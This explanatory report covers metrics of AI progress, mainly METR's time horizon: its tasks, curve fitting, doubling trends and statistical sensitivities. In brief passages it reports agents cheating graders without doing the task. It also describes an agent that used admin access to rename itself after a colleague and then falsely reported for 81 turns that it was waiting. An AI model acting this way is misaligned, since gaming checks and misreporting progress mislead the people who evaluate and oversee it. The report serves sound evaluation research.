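# Summary metrics of AI progress on long and high-stakes tasks

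## What a summary metric of AI progress has to do

A summary metric of AI progress is a single number that represents an AI model's capability, calculated from its results on many tasks. Companies quote these numbers when they release models, and researchers plot them against release dates to track the pace of progress. The best known is the time horizon, published by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Other metrics measure how often a system succeeds on every repeat of a task, how much damage its errors do, or its combined score on dozens of tests. Every summary metric leaves out most of the information in the underlying results, and different metrics preserve different parts of it.

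### Agents, benchmarks and task suites

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a model with tools (a command line, a browser, access to a bank account) and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again until it finishes a task. The software that runs this loop and carries out the model's tool calls is called the harness, or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

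A benchmark is a fixed test that many models take under the same rules. A benchmark for agents has a set of tasks, called the task suite, and a grader, usually a program that inspects the result of the agent's work and records a pass or a fail. SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark, has 500 problems from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the text of a reported issue and the code from before it was fixed, and writes a change. The grader then runs hidden tests, and the agent passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the ones that used to succeed still do. The agent's score is the percentage of problems it passes, often averaged over several attempts because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next.

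The score depends on the grader and the harness as well as the model, and their effect can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of research papers. Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

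Benchmarks are still used because they are cheap to run and repeatable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance from the US standards agency in January 2026. It recommends benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### Why a percentage score runs out

Suppose each new model makes half as many errors as the last. If the first scores 60%, the next four score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5, so progress appears to be slowing even though the error rate halved each time. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo had a similar problem when its old single-shot coding tests missed Opus 4.5's gains on longer and more complex work, and it was unimpressed by the model until it built a new test.

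Saturation is the state of a task suite when the best models solve nearly all of it, so that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a formula. They took the five best scores on a benchmark and compared the gap between first and fifth with the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. For a score $s$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error is about

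$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

Their saturation index equals $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the leading models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. They call saturation high when the index exceeds 0.7, which happens when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 exceeded 0.7.

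That count depends heavily on how benchmark size is measured. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a suite of $n$ tasks as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so 500 tasks count as 22. When they used the actual number of tasks instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. If a benchmark was a good test of an ability, its saturation is good news because models now have that ability.

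The ceiling may be well below 100%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed to six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. An agent that solved every sound problem and failed those 82 would score about 84%, so flaws in the benchmark may account for much of the apparent slowdown.

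OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing this benchmark too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Its lower count was 200 broken tasks out of 731, which leaves 531 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the top model must have passed at least 50 or so broken tasks. Some of those passes probably meant little, because some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

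### Long tasks and high-stakes tasks

A company gives an agent two jobs. The first is to move the company's booking software to a new database, which would take a competent engineer two days. The second is to pay a supplier's invoice by irreversible bank transfer, which would take a clerk two minutes.

The software job tests how much connected work the agent can complete. Suppose it takes a hundred steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent finishes about 37% of the time, but if it notices and repairs nine in ten mistakes, that rises to about 90%. A long job therefore tests memory and self-correction as well as skill at each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a long-horizon task similarly, as one whose outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies, or recovering over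 repeated interactions. A large number of steps isn't enough, since an agent stuck in a loop can take many steps on an easy task.

One run shows how connected work goes wrong. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs that an AI annotator read in full for the study, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through and became apparent much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

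A failed software job usually does little harm, because the company can run its tests, discard the attempt and start again. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful for such work if someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

For the payment, the metric has to measure instead how often the agent errs and how bad the errors are. If invoices are €20,000 each, even an agent that gets 99 payments in 100 right and misdirects the other one loses €200 per payment on average, a good deal more than two minutes of a clerk's time costs. Starting again doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues note that under current systems for saving and restoring an agent's state, a restored agent can issue a payment it has already made.

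A percentage score gives a misformatted answer and a deleted file the same weight, a problem Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They look instead to engineering fields that set targets specifically for the worst failures. US aviation, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The accuracy an agent needs also depends on whether a person is overseeing its work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same research group, suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

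How failures are distributed across tasks also matters. An agent with a 90% average success rate might fail the same tenth of its tasks every time, in which case its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. Or it might fail each task one time in ten, in which case it isn't fully reliable on any of them. The average is the same in both cases, which is why metrics such as pass^k are used. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task.

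A single job can also be both long and high-stakes. If the booking software is live and the agent has permission to delete customer records, the two-day job includes steps where a mistake can't be undone.

### Success curves, logarithmic scales and item response theory

A success curve plots a model's probability of success against task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. The curve usually starts high, for tasks of a minute or less, and falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

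The times humans take to complete tasks vary too widely to plot usefully on a linear axis. If a ten-centimetre axis ran to two working days, or 960 minutes, every task under an hour and a half would fall in the first centimetre. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so one minute to two takes up as much room as eight hours to sixteen, and a two-day task lies about ten doublings above a one-minute task. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line when plotted over time on this scale. Equal distances on the scale do not necessarily mean equal differences in difficulty, though. Researchers need data to determine whether going from 4 minutes to 8 is as large an advance as going from 4 hours to 8.

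Item response theory comes from educational testing, and it estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who passed what. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to language models. If $\theta$ is a model's ability and $b$ a task's difficulty, then

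$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, two units to 88%, and three to 95%. The curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so a model can keep gaining ability while its percentage score hardly moves.

If every AI model attempts every task, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their raw scores. It is more useful when they attempted different tasks, because it can account for one model's tasks being harder than another's. More elaborate versions also give more weight to tasks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. But *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, far fewer than the people who sit a large human exam, so their estimates of difficulty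 are much less precise.

### Four tests for a metric

Any summary metric of AI progress can be judged by whether its unit is meaningful, whether scores can still rise, how uncertain it is, and whether it measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity).

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, and an ability of 1.7 in the Rasch model is even harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. One remedy is to tie ability to an outside quantity that people understand. The Lexile framework did this for reading, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe METR's use of human time as the same approach in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. This works only to the extent that the outside quantity tracks difficulty for AI models, which it may not. NIST, the US standards agency, tested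 22 models on a set of difficult science questions and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*).

A summary metric needs tasks that the best models still fail. It can saturate even if its unit, such as hours, has no upper limit, because the suite contains a limited number of tasks. If the longest task in a suite takes a person two days, a claim that a model can handle two-week tasks is an extrapolation. Larger suites seem to take longer to saturate. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation in the data of Akhtar and colleagues, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

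Uncertainty is usually reported as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals it produced would contain the true value. For an accuracy score, the interval extends about two standard errors either way. A model that passes 80% of 500 tasks has an interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%, and with 100 tasks the range widens to about 72% to 88%. The true value depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the wider population. Rare errors are even harder to measure. After 300 payments without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a rate above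 one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 payments in a row without a mistake.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. In social science, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. One sign of validity is that tests of the same ability agree, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another. Another is that the pattern of agreement distinguishes that ability from others. A benchmark can lose validity over time, as SWE-bench Verified did when its scores came to depend partly on what models had already seen. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, evidently from its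 training data, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

Benchmark makers have often skipped the last two tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about half offered any evidence of construct validity. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so it misses most of the agent benchmarks now in use. Validity also depends on the claim a benchmark is used to support. A suite of two-day software jobs, each run in a sealed environment that is wiped afterwards, could measure very well how much connected work an agent can complete but provide almost no evidence about whether to trust it with the payment.

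## How METR measures time horizons and what the trend shows

METR designed the time horizon to measure how much connected work an agent can complete. Few of its tasks punish a single mistake, so the metric applies to long tasks, such as a two-day software job, but hardly at all to high-stakes ones, such as a bank transfer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released that year, had a horizon of two seconds. By May 2026, METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it had almost no tasks long enough to measure such a model properly.

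### The tasks

METR took its first 170 tasks from three sources so that one scale could cover models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, such as repairing a language model whose internal table of words had been scrambled. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are one-step questions that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them before seeing any AI attempts at them. Without SWAA, the oldest models would have had no measurable horizon, because even GPT-3 failed every task in the other two sets.

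Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to use a graphics chip, aiming for a 30-fold speed-up |

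Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its estimates, gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task. Each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

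### How long the tasks take people

For most of the longer tasks, METR paid skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts. They averaged about five years of relevant experience and worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR's own staff timed the one-step questions in a special web app, because the usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. In all, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

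A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean suits completion times because they tend to differ by multiples, and it treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal and opposite. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted AI success better than the ordinary average. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

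Leaving out the failed attempts matters more, because only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the failures are weak evidence of how hard a task would be for an AI model, because some baseliners lacked the right expertise and others gave up early when the payment scheme made it more profitable to try a different task. But if three people finish a task in five hours and three more give up after eight, the recorded time is five hours, which is probably too short. This would tend to make the models' measured horizons too short, and the problem is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

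METR also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners, as if they were another model. It expected about eight hours, because it paid them for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because of the payment scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Such a comparison would imply that o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

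If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it should take, as was done for 21 of the original tasks. Both the timed attempts and the estimates are imprecise. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR staff also watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

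Even so, the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI models, unlike the difficulty labels that NIST checked on its science questions. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' average success rate against the logarithm of human time, a straight line explained about 80% of the variation.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a separate set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. The basic harness lets the model issue one command at a time and shows it the result. OpenAI's o1 struggled to use tools in this harness, so METR gave it another in which it proposed six commands, rated each twice and ran the one with the best average rating.

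The agent then attempts every task in the main suite several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For a RE-Bench problem, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

In some passing runs, the agent cheats by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR looks for these runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review any flagged runs before the results count. The whole process, with around 1,000 runs, usually takes at least one to two weeks, though METR says one day would be enough if nothing broke.

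### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR then fits a success curve to each agent's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression in the brackets is zero and $p$ is 50%.

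This is close to the Rasch model, with $\ln h$ as the agent's ability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long humans take instead of estimating it from the agents' results, so an agent's score is in minutes or hours and doesn't depend on which other agents METR has tested. Unlike the Rasch model, METR's also gives each agent its own slope.

Take an agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. For a 30-minute task, $\ln 120 - \ln 30$ is about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.83, and $\sigma(0.83)$ is about 0.70, so the agent should succeed 70% of the time. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

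| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 32 hours | 16% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer. The agent still completes 30% of eight-hour tasks, which are 16 times as long as half-hour ones. With a slope of 1.2 and the same horizon, its success rate would fall from 84% on half-hour tasks to 16% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon alone therefore doesn't determine how often the agent fails on short tasks.

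To find $h$ and $\beta$, a computer looks for the curve that makes the agent's actual results most probable. It maximises the sum

$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_i \ln p_i + (1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $S_i$ is the share of runs the agent passed on task $i$, $p_i$ is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and $w_i$ is the task's weight. Suppose the agent passes a 30-minute task in six runs out of eight, so $S_i$ is 0.75. Ignoring the weight, a curve that predicts 70% for this task scores −0.57 on it, and one that predicts 30% scores −0.99. The first curve is better on this task, and the best curve overall has the highest total.

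The weights stop groups of similar tasks from dominating. For example, HCAST has a family of tasks in which the agent constructs crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one size can probably make others. Each task in a family of $n$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

### How precise a horizon is

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the time horizon might vary with a different selection of tasks. METR draws task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It recalculates the weights and fits a new curve to get a horizon. After thousands of repetitions (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000),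 the middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

The confidence intervals are wide. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in METR's note on limitations that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so the intervals don't account for errors in them.

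Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the models attempt the same tasks. If METR picked tasks that are unusually easy for AI models, every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratio between two horizons would change much less. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any single model's horizon. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

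### The seven-month doubling

To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by $b$ per day in natural logarithms, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$ days. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. A rough check using only two models gives a similar result. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, in a little over six years. That is about 11.7 doublings, or one roughly every six months, which is slightly faster than the fitted line because o3 was above the trend.

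If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year, so halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of about 3.3, and one of 3.6 months gives about 10.

Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the horizon of any particular model. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is roughly eight doublings longer. At the 218 days per doubling they assumed, models would reach it in 4.8 years. If every horizon were really half as long as measured, it would take only 0.6 years more. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

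The straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale is an empirical finding, and it could change. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data far better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential. Growth could also speed up. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential at some point to reach such a system.

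Part of the growth came from better self-correction. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, from the following year. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. That may be because o1 solved the easier tasks, so the ones it failed were harder.

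### Time Horizon 1.1 and the faster recent trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. It then measured 14 models again, including these:

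| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min (170–729) |

The older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up, so the line through them became steeper:

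| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

The first row hardly tests the new suite, because METR couldn't easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. In the other two rows, progress looks faster on the new suite than on the old one. On both suites, it looks faster when the starting date is later. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. It predicts that growth will slow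 in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

Growth has probably sped up since 2023, but the exact rate is much less certain. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, which by itself would change the slope. The latest models' horizons also depend most on the longest tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated times for the other 26. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For instance, if researchers overestimated how long these tasks take, the newest models' horizons would be too high while GPT-4's stayed about right, and growth would look faster than it was.

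### Twelve hours and the 16-hour ceiling

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on February 20, 2026. On March 3 it corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and put the horizon for Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, gives an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper end is twice as long as any task in the suite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 5.9 hours.

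METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the new suite as nearly saturated. In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and on May 8 it published the result with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

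Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so passing one more of them can move an agent's success rate on these tasks from 40% to 60%, past the 50% mark. METR therefore gives no precise figures in this range. It says the suite could still show that a future model was much more capable than the current best, but not by how much.

The estimates for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview still suggest that growth had not slowed by the spring of 2026. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours. Mythos Preview, which METR tested about four months later, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, an increase of at least 1.7 doublings. However, the two confidence intervals overlap.

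METR's page had no newer estimates when Metavert checked it in early October 2026. Anyone fitting a trend to the published data now has to decide how to handle the ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but the trend line can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down beyond 16 hours.

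Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, timing people on HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and the set of timings is still incomplete. The writer expects making and timing tasks to get exponentially harder, and the tasks to become less valid as a measure, partly because most jobs of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Meanwhile, a METR researcher who published forecasts for the whole of 2026 on January 14 wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

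### What a two-hour horizon means

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls METR's chart a Rorschach test. Some optimists take it as proof that human-level AI is close, and some company heads have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure how close either outcome is, and even careful summaries of it can mislead. *METR Time Horizons*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the horizon as based on "the longest task that the model can complete" before explaining the method correctly. That phrase can mislead because the agent in the worked example, which has a two-hour horizon, completes 30% of eight-hour tasks and fails 30% of half-hour ones.

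A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go.

METR's baseliners know their field but have never seen the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project can be much quicker. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few real problems from METR's own code. One took a maintainer of the code 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes, and across the problems they compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents' success rates matched what their horizons predicted only when task length was measured by the contractors' times. A company that expects an agent with a two-hour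 horizon to do work that takes an experienced employee two hours will probably be disappointed, because that work might take a newcomer a day or more.

The horizon also applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's note, Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, but those for visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

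A 50% success rate at two hours could mean that the agent always completes half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5's results fell between the two. Its horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again can help with the tasks where results were mixed, but more attempts of the same kind probably would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

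## How far the time horizon depends on statistical choices

METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The same runs can also give estimates of 9, 7 or even 5 hours, depending on the shape of the success curve, the tasks included and the allowance for errors in the human times. Alexander Barry of METR examined these choices in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it was then the strongest model on the suite, which had few tasks hard enough to estimate its success curve precisely.

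| Analysis of the Opus 4.6 runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method before March 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| METR's current method | 12 hours |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | 9 hours |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

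All of these figures fall inside the published interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, though the last one barely does. But every alternative to the current method gives a shorter horizon, so the 12-hour estimate is probably too high.

### The regularization error

The mistake METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep curves. METR's software maximised $CL - \beta^2$, where $L$ is the sum METR meant to maximise, $\beta$ is the slope and $C$ was 10. Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop a flexible curve from following noise. METR's curve has only two parameters, and Barry saw no good reason to pull its slope towards zero.

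The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong models. Suppose an agent passes 70% of two-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. A curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at 8.2 hours, while one with a slope of 0.5 falls to 50% at 10.9 hours. A shallower curve shortens the horizons of weak models, because they fail most of the suite and their horizons lie at the short end of the data.

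METR kept the penalty in its code but raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The error had widened the gap between old and new models, but correcting it hardly changed the trend. According to Metavert, METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. In January, before the correction and with fewer models, it was 131 days.

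### Mistakes on easy tasks

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and one such failure has a large effect on the fit. If the predicted chance of success was 99.9%, a failed run adds $\ln 0.001$, or −6.9, to the log-likelihood, compared with −0.7 if the predicted chance was 50%. These large penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which gives a strong model a longer 50% horizon.

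Barry demonstrated the problem by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a pass. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, almost doubled to more than two hours. A model near the top of the suite could therefore lose a quarter of its 50% horizon by no longer failing short tasks. None of the other models Barry checked showed a substantial drop.

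In METR's note on limitations, Kwa explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it passes only a fifth of the time, because a curve with two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately. He would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. METR hadn't adopted one, partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand.

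Barry tried eleven alternative methods for estimating the time horizon. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Another used a curve from survival analysis, treating failure at a task as a death. The simplest averaged the success rates of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% success level and 2 at the 80% level. The estimates for most other models varied less.

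To compare the methods, Barry removed one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. Giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even with a shared slope, METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The simpler of their two statistical models is

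$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$, $\beta$ is the shared slope and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula with a shared slope is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline that can bend but never fall. Barry had also tried splines, without beating the shared-slope curve, but he fitted a separate one to each AI model. A single spline for all 26 has far more data behind it.

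Their second model uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty:

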